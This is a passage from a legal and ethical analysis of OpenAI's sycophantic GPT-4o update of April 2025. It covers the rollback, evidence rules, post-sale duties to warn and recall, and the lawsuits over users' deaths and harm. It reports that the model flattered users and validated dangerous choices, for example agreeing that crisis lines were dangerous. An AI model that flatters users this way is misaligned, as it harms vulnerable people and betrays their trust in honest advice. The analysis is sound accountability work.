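Rule 407, the federal rule against using later safeguards to prove negligence, also bars a plaintiff from using them to prove a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. It covers only measures that would have made the earlier injury less likely. California's version, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, applies to the cases in the coordinated proceeding and bars such evidence only as proof of negligence or culpable conduct.

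The difference matters because the Raines and Carrier are also suing under strict liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that section 1151 doesn't apply to such claims. A California judge could therefore let jurors consider a later fix when deciding whether GPT-4o was defective but tell them to ignore it when deciding whether OpenAI was negligent, which they may find difficult.

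Both rules cover only measures taken after the injury, so the dates matter again.

| Evidence | Negligence claim in California | Strict liability claim in California | Either claim in federal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rollback, for someone hurt before it | Inadmissible to prove fault | Admissible | Inadmissible to prove fault or defect |
| The rollback, for someone hurt after it | Admissible | Admissible | Admissible |
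| GPT-5 and the parental controls of September 2025, for someone hurt before them | Inadmissible to prove fault | Admissible | Inadmissible to prove fault or defect |
| OpenAI's account of its testing before the launch | Usually admissible | Usually admissible | Usually admissible |

Brooks and Carrier could tell a jury about the rollback because it came before the injuries they allege. A user whom the update hurt on 26 April couldn't offer the rollback as proof of negligence, because it would be a later repair. The rule therefore protects OpenAI more against the people with the best claims over the update itself than against the people who are suing.

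The rollback came after Adam Raine's death, but it restored the version he had probably been using in his last weeks. It wouldn't have made his death less likely, so it isn't the kind of measure these rules exclude, but for the same reason it proves almost nothing about the Raines' case.

California courts, like federal ones, may make an exception when a defendant disputes that a precaution was feasible. If OpenAI claimed it could not have tested for sycophancy in April 2025, a plaintiff could answer that it promised such tests in May and published scores in August. OpenAI can avoid this by conceding that testing was feasible and arguing only that it wasn't reasonably necessary. Plaintiffs may also use a later measure to contradict a witness. If an executive testified that the April update was as safe as OpenAI could have made it, a plaintiff could ask why the company withdrew it. Judges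 tend to apply this second exception narrowly, because almost any later repair contradicts a defendant who says it was careful.

Whether OpenAI's postmortem is protected depends on which sentences a plaintiff wants to use. Its promises to add sycophancy tests and to let testers' doubts stop a launch describe later measures, so they fall under the rules much as the measures themselves do. Its statements that no sycophancy test existed and that some testers had found the model "slightly off" describe events before the launch. Publishing those facts would not have prevented an injury, and many federal courts have held for this reason that an investigation after an accident is not a remedial measure. OpenAI could ask a judge to remove the promises, but that would leave in the facts that hurt its case.

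The law limits the use of later repairs as evidence of negligence for two reasons. First, a repair is weak evidence of earlier carelessness, since people learn even from accidents that no one could have prevented. In 1869 the English judge Baron Bramwell mocked the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". Second, courts don't want to discourage a company from fixing a danger by letting the fix help someone sue.

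The second reason applies only weakly to the rollback. The California court in *Ault* doubted that a mass manufacturer would leave a defect alone just to keep evidence from a jury, because doing so would lead to more injuries, lawsuits and bad publicity. OpenAI had 500 million users and was already being ridiculed, so it would surely have withdrawn the update even if the withdrawal could be used as evidence against it.

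OpenAI needed much more encouragement to publish the postmortem than to roll back the update. It had strong reasons to make the rollback anyway, but nobody forced it to disclose that testers had been uneasy, and a cautious lawyer would probably have advised against it. Yet the law gives more protection to the rollback than to the disclosure. A broader rule could protect honest accounts of failure, but it would also keep the best evidence from people who had been hurt. A reasonable compromise might be to protect a company's opinions about its mistakes, such as "the wrong call", while letting plaintiffs use the facts.

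### Blaming the model

Carrier also relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect in January 2026, after Alice's death, so OpenAI may dispute whether it applies to her case.

In a case about the April update, the law would bar OpenAI from arguing, roughly, that it wasn't responsible for the flattery because the model taught itself to flatter. The argument would be weak even without the law, because OpenAI chose the reward signals, combined the changes and released the result.

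OpenAI has a better argument under the law, which still lets defendants dispute causation, foreseeability and how much of the fault belongs to others. It could argue that a careful developer would not have expected several helpful changes to make the model sycophantic. The law allows a jury to accept that argument, but it is harder to make because researchers had already warned developers about training on users' approval.

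### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, because OpenAI's terms barred people under 18 from using it without a parent's consent and prohibited using it for self-harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT.

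The misuse argument seems the weakest of these. Manufacturers in California generally have to allow for misuse they can reasonably foresee, and OpenAI tested its models' answers about suicide because it knew people would raise the subject. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. If so, that record should have triggered OpenAI's own age rule.

The 100 referrals are a more serious point, because they suggest that the safeguards worked much of the time, which is some evidence of care. But they also mean that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. Carrier's complaint contains similar evidence on both sides. GPT-4o gave Alice a crisis number and wrote that it would not help her die, but it also agreed with her that crisis lines were dangerous.

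Adam told ChatGPT that he had felt suicidal since he was about 11, and a jury could conclude that he might have died even without ChatGPT. Under the substantial-factor test, though, his parents need only show that the chatbot made a real contribution to his death. OpenAI could more easily defend against a claim based on the April update alone, because Adam died before it was released.

In a Florida federal court, OpenAI is defending a suit by a woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This defence is stronger against the family of someone a user killed than against a family suing over harm to the user. OpenAI may not be able to predict a murder, but by May 2025 it had considerable evidence that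 a flattering chatbot could harm its user.

Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow has told the court OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defence, so the company is evidently also relying on free speech. Plaintiffs try to avoid this defence by suing over a product's design rather than particular sentences. The April update suits their approach unusually well because OpenAI has explained publicly that a change in training altered how the model treated users on every subject, which sounds much more like a design decision than the expression of an opinion.

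OpenAI's answer to the eight states has been more political. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the company said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* quotes a fuller statement, in which the company said that "no system can be perfect" and that many other AI products lack its protections for young users. OpenAI wants rules that cover the whole industry and "not just one company". That is a fair request to make of a legislature, but in court it amounts to an argument from industry custom, which failed for the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*.

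## What a developer owes once it discovers the tendency

OpenAI's best excuse for launching the April update was that it did not know how the updated model would respond to users. That excuse stopped applying on Sunday 27 April 2025, when by OpenAI's own account the problem was clear. The company therefore knew about the fault while users were still getting flattering answers on Monday.

A developer that discovers the tendency still owes reasonable care, but what is reasonable depends on what it knows. On the invented figures used earlier for Hand's formula, delaying the launch by a week would have cost users $5 million in convenience and prevented an expected loss of $1.5 million. The expected loss was that low because the update might have been harmless and an investigation might have found nothing. By Sunday, OpenAI knew that the model was sycophantic and how to remove it. On the same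 figures, keeping it for another week would have preserved $5 million in convenience but caused 500 serious injuries, a loss of $10 million.

Continuing to expose users can also become reckless, depending on how serious the developer knows the risk to be. If the update had still been in use after 2 May, when OpenAI wrote that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health, the company would have struggled to answer a charge of recklessness. It had already withdrawn the update, so any such charge has to concern what it failed to fix, such as the flattery that remained in the restored model.

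*Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (Groban, 2026), a California Supreme Court decision, makes a similar distinction. When California courts decide whether to exempt a type of conduct from the general duty of care, they give little weight to the moral blame that attaches to ordinary carelessness. They give moral blame more weight when the defendant actually knows of a hidden danger and takes no reasonable step against it, or has much greater control over the risk than the people exposed to it.

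### Why discovery creates duties

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, each of which can give way to a weightier one. One is the duty to make reparation for a previous wrongful act. If OpenAI was negligent in launching the update, it owed reparation to anyone the update hurt. A reasonable error would not create this duty, so a duty to repair the damage would need some other basis.

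The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong but still owes the owner for the furniture. OpenAI likewise exposed users to a risk for the sake of a better product, without asking them. But the hiker knowingly destroys someone's property, while a developer that makes a reasonable error doesn't know the error will hurt anyone. If faultless mistakes always created a duty to pay, every seller would in effect be insuring its customers against harm from its products.

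Someone who creates a risk without fault has more reason to stop it and warn people than to pay compensation. If a lorry leaks oil through no fault of the driver, the driver should put out a warning sign, even if they owe nothing to a cyclist who has already slipped on it.

Margaret Urban Walker's *Moral Repair* (2006) offers another reason to be open about what happened. Walker argues that wrongdoing damages the trust and shared expectations that people live by, and that repairing the damage involves acknowledging the wrong and giving people reason to trust again. On this view, quietly replacing the model would not have met all of OpenAI's duties, even if nobody had come to further harm.

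### Warnings and recalls in American law

American courts often consult the Restatements, summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 10 of the volume on products liability makes a seller liable for failing to warn people after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned them. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012) sets out the four conditions:

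1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
3. A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Section 11, on recalls, is much more favourable to manufacturers. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall, or if the seller has chosen to carry one out and does so carelessly. Bexis (2024), on a defence lawyers' blog, collects dozens of decisions in which courts refused to impose a broader duty. The Restatement's drafters worried that manufacturers would face "incalculable costs" if every safety improvement obliged them to recall older products.

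California law is less clear than that list suggests. Bexis cites *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), in which the state's Supreme Court declined to hold a drug company liable for leaving an over-the-counter medicine on the market. But the court gave weight to a federal regulator's conclusion that warnings were enough, and no regulator had reached such a conclusion about ChatGPT.

*CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (Judicial Council of California, 2025) is a standard jury instruction on negligent failure to recall or retrofit a product. The plaintiff must show that the manufacturer learned of the danger after the sale, that a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or retrofitted the product, and that the failure to do so was a substantial factor in the harm. The instruction cites a 1972 case in which a manufacturer told owners that its machine was unsafe and offered to correct it for $500. The court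 held that a jury could still find the manufacturer negligent.

Section 39 of the Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm sets out a more general rule. Someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce that harm, even if the original conduct was blameless. Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review new work, gives the example of a man who lends his neighbour a car that he believes is safe. That evening his wife tells him that the brakes were sluggish, but he doesn't warn the neighbour. If the neighbour crashes the next day, the owner may be liable, even though he did nothing wrong by lending the car.

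OpenAI was in much the same position on Sunday, even if the launch was a reasonable error. But section 39 covers physical harm, so it would help someone who became ill after stopping their medication, not someone who lost their savings. The harm must also be of a type characteristic of the conduct, which an illness encouraged by a sycophantic chatbot probably is. The rule has support in 32 American jurisdictions, yet Jotwell reports that, outside Texas and West Virginia, courts in each have relied on it in fewer than ten cases. A plaintiff could use it against OpenAI but would find few precedents.

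### Where hosted software fits badly

The rules on warnings and recalls are designed for products that leave their maker's control on a particular day. ChatGPT never leaves OpenAI's control, because OpenAI's own computers produce every answer. A forklift manufacturer that refuses a recall leaves old machines with their owners, but OpenAI would have kept supplying new flattering answers if it had left the April update in use. A plaintiff could therefore have alleged ordinary negligence without relying on any duty to recall.

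The usual reasons against a duty to recall are also weaker here. Manufacturers may have to find thousands of machines, persuade owners to return them and pay for replacements, whereas OpenAI replaced its model for everyone in about a day. The drafters' worry about improvements still applies to some extent, because a developer should be able to release a better model without being considered negligent for having offered the earlier one.

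Replacing software can also fix less than recalling a machine. Once a heater has been returned, it can't burn its owner again, but people may keep following a chatbot's bad advice after the model is withdrawn, so they may still need a warning.

### Six duties and what OpenAI did

These moral and legal grounds support six duties. Some go further than a court would require.

| Duty | Main limit | What OpenAI did | Verdict |
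|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the exposure | The developer may take the time it needs to avoid new faults | Changed the instructions on Sunday night and replaced the model by the end of Tuesday | Met for the April update, not fully for the March version |
| Check earlier versions | Only versions in use or about to return to use | Published no comparison | Not shown to be met |
| Warn those exposed | Only if a warning could still help | Posted on X and its website | Not met |
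| Help those harmed | Compensation only if the model contributed to the injury | Announced no help for users of the update | Apparently not met |
| Correct the process | Reasonable tests, not a perfect model | Added sycophancy tests and other checks | Largely met |
| Disclose the causes | Users' privacy and genuine trade secrets | Published a detailed postmortem within a week | Largely met |

OpenAI has a strong case that it stopped exposure to the April update quickly enough. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he remembered thinking "We need to solve it frickin' quickly" when teams gathered in an improvised war room on Monday. By then OpenAI had changed the model's instructions. Spending a day on the rollback was reasonable, because a failed replacement could have disrupted a service that people also used for urgent questions. The best argument against OpenAI is that Altman had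 agreed on Friday that the model flattered people, so the duty may have begun two days earlier.

Checking earlier versions would have taken little extra time. A carmaker that finds a faulty brake in this year's model should check last year's if the two share parts. OpenAI could have given the January, March and April versions the same bad business plans and messages from imaginary users in distress. It had good reason to, since Altman's complaint about flattery had covered more than one update. Staff may well have compared the versions in the war room, but OpenAI told the public only that the restored version gave "more balanced responses", without saying by how much.

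### Reverting to a version that still flattered

OpenAI replaced a very sycophantic model with one that was probably less so by returning to the March version. This was a sensible emergency measure, because a developer can't spend a week finding the ideal replacement while a worse model is in use. Hundreds of millions of people had already used the March version for a month, so its faults were less likely to surprise anyone, and an even older version might have worked badly with newer features.

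Those reasons justify the choice for a few days or weeks, but OpenAI did not release a successor to the March version for 100 days. During that time it had to keep asking whether it could reasonably do more. Hand's formula can help compare the options. Suppose the March version did one-twentieth as much harm as the April update, or 25 serious injuries a week, with a total weekly loss of $500,000. If its gains in mathematics, science and coding were worth one cent a week to each user, going back to an older version would have cost users $5 million a week. On these figures, OpenAI could reasonably keep the March version.

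Cheaper precautions are easier to justify. Suppose five people spend four weeks, at a cost of $200,000, building break reminders and an automatic check for very long, unusually agreeable conversations. If these measures prevent a tenth of the harm, or $50,000 of harm a week, they make up for their cost in four weeks. The strongest criticism is therefore that OpenAI added so little protection when it kept the March version, not that it kept that version at all.

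OpenAI adjusted the instructions of the GPT-4o version that stayed in use, and it was working on the problem. In June Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave colleagues a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman later acknowledged that ChatGPT could cause "serious problems" for a very small share of users who were mentally fragile. These facts show that OpenAI was concerned, but they also make its lack of simple protections that spring and summer harder to excuse.

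A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI voluntarily recalled the update but did so carelessly, which section 11 covers. Some states make this difficult. LexPlug's *Ostendorf v. Clark Equipment Co* summarises a Kentucky decision about a forklift that was not defective when sold. Under that decision, a company that chooses to retrofit such a product is liable for doing so badly only if it increased the risk, took over somebody else's duty or harmed a person who relied on its efforts. The March version that OpenAI restored was probably safer than the April update, so a plaintiff would need to show reliance, for instance that they trusted ChatGPT more after reading that OpenAI had fixed it.

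In *Gilead*, patients claimed that the drugmaker had delayed a safer HIV drug to protect its profits, but they conceded that the drug they took was not defective. The court held that Gilead owed them no duty to release the newer drug sooner. Someone harmed by the March version should therefore argue that it was itself defective, not merely that OpenAI should have finished GPT-5 earlier.

The court's reasoning has less force against a plaintiff who wanted an older GPT-4o restored. Groban stressed that a drug company can't reliably know that a new drug is safer until it runs large trials. The older GPT-4o had already served millions of people, and OpenAI would not have had to invent it or seek approval for it. OpenAI would still have needed to check that the older version flattered users less.

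### Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o

Some users had the opposite complaint, that OpenAI was taking away a model they relied on. OpenAI had encouraged them to confide in ChatGPT and profited when they came back, so it could not dismiss their attachment as a personal quirk. But they had no general right to keep the model. A company can withdraw a product it considers unsafe even if some customers like it. Flattery can also hurt people who never chose it, such as a user's partner when the chatbot tells the user to end the relationship.

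GPT-4o's users had a better claim to a considerate withdrawal of the model, with time to adjust, access to their old conversations and help for those who took it badly. OpenAI handled this poorly in August 2025, when it removed GPT-4o on the day it launched GPT-5 and restored it only after protests. For the final retirement in 2026, it gave 15 days' notice, acknowledged that the loss would be frustrating and promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when".

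The argument that adults should be free to choose GPT-4o is strongest if they know what they are choosing. OpenAI had measured GPT-4o as nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement, and a fair offer would have included that result next to the model's name as well as in a technical document. Even then, a user whom GPT-4o had convinced they were a genius might have taken the warning as proof that OpenAI was trying to silence an ally.

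OpenAI could also give attached users much of what they wanted without the flattery, because a model can be less sycophantic and still be friendly. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice had about the same effect on people's judgment whether its style was warm or neutral.

### Warning the people exposed

OpenAI's clearest failure was in warning users. Of section 10's four conditions, only the fourth, whether the risk justified the burden of warning them, is open to much dispute. OpenAI knew by 2 May that the update could endanger people, and it could reach most of them through their accounts. Users could have acted on a warning by checking the model's advice with a doctor or a friend.

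In *Jenks*, the judge let a claim go forward against Textron, a golf car manufacturer, for failing to warn after the sale. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack. Textron's only warning about riding there was on the dashboard, where a person on the back would not see it. OpenAI's posts on X and its website had a similar defect, because most people who used ChatGPT for advice had no reason to look there. The small notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not help either, because it did not mention that the model had been too ready to agree with users.

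OpenAI's best defence is that a warning to every user would have taken up too much attention and done too little good. Suppose the update seriously harmed 350 people in five days, and a warning would have spared one in ten of them an average loss of $20,000. The benefit would have been $700,000. If 500 million people each spent five seconds reading the warning, and their time was worth $10 an hour, the cost would have been almost $7 million. People also learn to ignore frequent warnings.

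OpenAI could have avoided interrupting everybody by attaching a notice to conversations from 24 to 29 April, which users would see only if they reopened one. The notice could have said that ChatGPT had been too agreeable on those days, and that anyone it had encouraged to stop a treatment or cut off their family should talk to someone they trusted. If 1% of users had read it, their reading time would have been worth about $70,000. Some of the people most at risk would have missed it, which is a reason to publicise the problem as well.

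Nobody knows how well such a notice would have worked. Cheng and colleagues found that telling people a reply came from an AI did little to reduce its influence. A notice that a particular piece of advice came from a faulty model is more specific and might have worked better. It could also have alerted relatives and doctors, who were better able than the user to recognize a delusion.

### Searching conversations for people at risk

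A more precise warning would go only to users whom the model had encouraged to do something dangerous, but OpenAI would have to search private conversations to find them. People tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell their family, and some would stop confiding in it, or stop asking for help, if they thought the company was reading their conversations.

How much a search invades privacy depends on what the company does with the results. Software that counts risky conversations without identifying anyone intrudes very little. Showing the user an automatic message intrudes more, and letting an employee read the conversation intrudes even more. Calling the police or a relative is the most serious step and can put the user in danger if the software is wrong.

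Even very good software would make many errors. Suppose 0.07% of 500 million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 315,000 people and wrongly flag about 5 million, so only about 6% of the people it flagged would show such signs. That is accurate enough to justify sending a gentle message about checking advice, but far too inaccurate to justify sending the police.

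OpenAI would have been justified in running a limited search after the rollback. Software could have searched only the conversations from those five days for replies that praised a user for stopping medication or harming themselves, then shown a message to each user who had received such a reply, without any employee reading the text. OpenAI was already searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, so it had little basis for objecting to such searches in principle. Its later searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm go further than this one would have, because parents can get an alert if their child indicates a plan to harm themselves.

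### Helping those harmed and correcting the process

A developer can't compensate everyone its model flattered, and it needs some evidence before paying for an injury. OpenAI can fairly point out that none of the best-known plaintiffs has tied an injury to the five days of the April update. But to find out whether it has hurt anyone, a company needs a way for people to report serious harm and someone to read the reports. Allan Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the psychological harm he had suffered and got largely generic replies.

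Textron made a similar mistake. In 2003 a lawyer for the family of a man killed in a fall from one of its golf cars asked the company to put a warning on the back. According to the federal district court in New Hampshire, Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently did not pass the information on within the company. Textron began putting warnings on the back of its cars in 2008, two years after Jenks fell. An unread complaint leaves the person who sent it without help and may delay a repair that would protect others.

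OpenAI did better at correcting its process. It added the sycophancy tests it had lacked and used them on GPT-5. Critics can reply that the company never said whether it would stop rewarding models for thumbs-up ratings. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher whom Georgetown Law quotes, said that fully addressing sycophancy would take "more substantial changes to how models are developed and trained". That is probably true, but the duty to take reasonable care doesn't require a developer to solve an open research problem. A developer that tests properly and holds back bad models can meet that duty while still working on better training.

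The company also disclosed most of what the public needed to understand the failure. It could reasonably withhold users' conversations and the exact details of its training. It had less reason to withhold the sycophancy scores of the March and April versions, which would have shown users how much the rollback had reduced sycophancy. Three months later, Georgetown Law had found only high-level summaries of the fixes and no independent check of whether they worked.

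### Whether blame discourages candour

Much of the case against OpenAI's launch depends on facts that OpenAI volunteered. If critics and courts use those facts to condemn the company, other developers may disclose less. The California Supreme Court raised a related concern in *Gilead*, warning that manufacturers might avoid testing safety improvements if plaintiffs could later use the early findings against them.

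The worry is reasonable. Suppose an honest postmortem costs a developer $10 million in claims and lost business, and the facts have a 40% chance of coming out if it says nothing. If the facts cost it $10 million either way, silence has an expected cost of only $4 million. For silence to be at least as expensive as honesty, a developer caught hiding the facts would have to lose at least $25 million in total, including a penalty of at least $15 million for hiding them.

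Excusing the original carelessness is a poor way to close that gap. It would deny an injured user compensation because the company was honest, and a developer could release a model carelessly, knowing that a frank apology would settle the matter. The law already treats liability for the sale separately from liability for what the company does afterwards. *Post-Sale Duties*, a guide from the insurer Medmarc, explains that a manufacturer can't escape liability for selling a defective product by issuing a warning later. A manufacturer can also be liable for what it fails to do after the sale, even if the product was not defective when sold.

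Regulators and courts can reward candour without reducing compensation for the injured, by lowering fines and punitive damages for a developer that discloses a failure promptly and raising them for one that hides it. Legislators can also require developers to report serious failures, so that honest companies are no longer at a disadvantage. OpenAI's postmortem would count heavily in its favour when a court considered punishment, but a user who proved that a careless launch had injured them should still receive full compensation.
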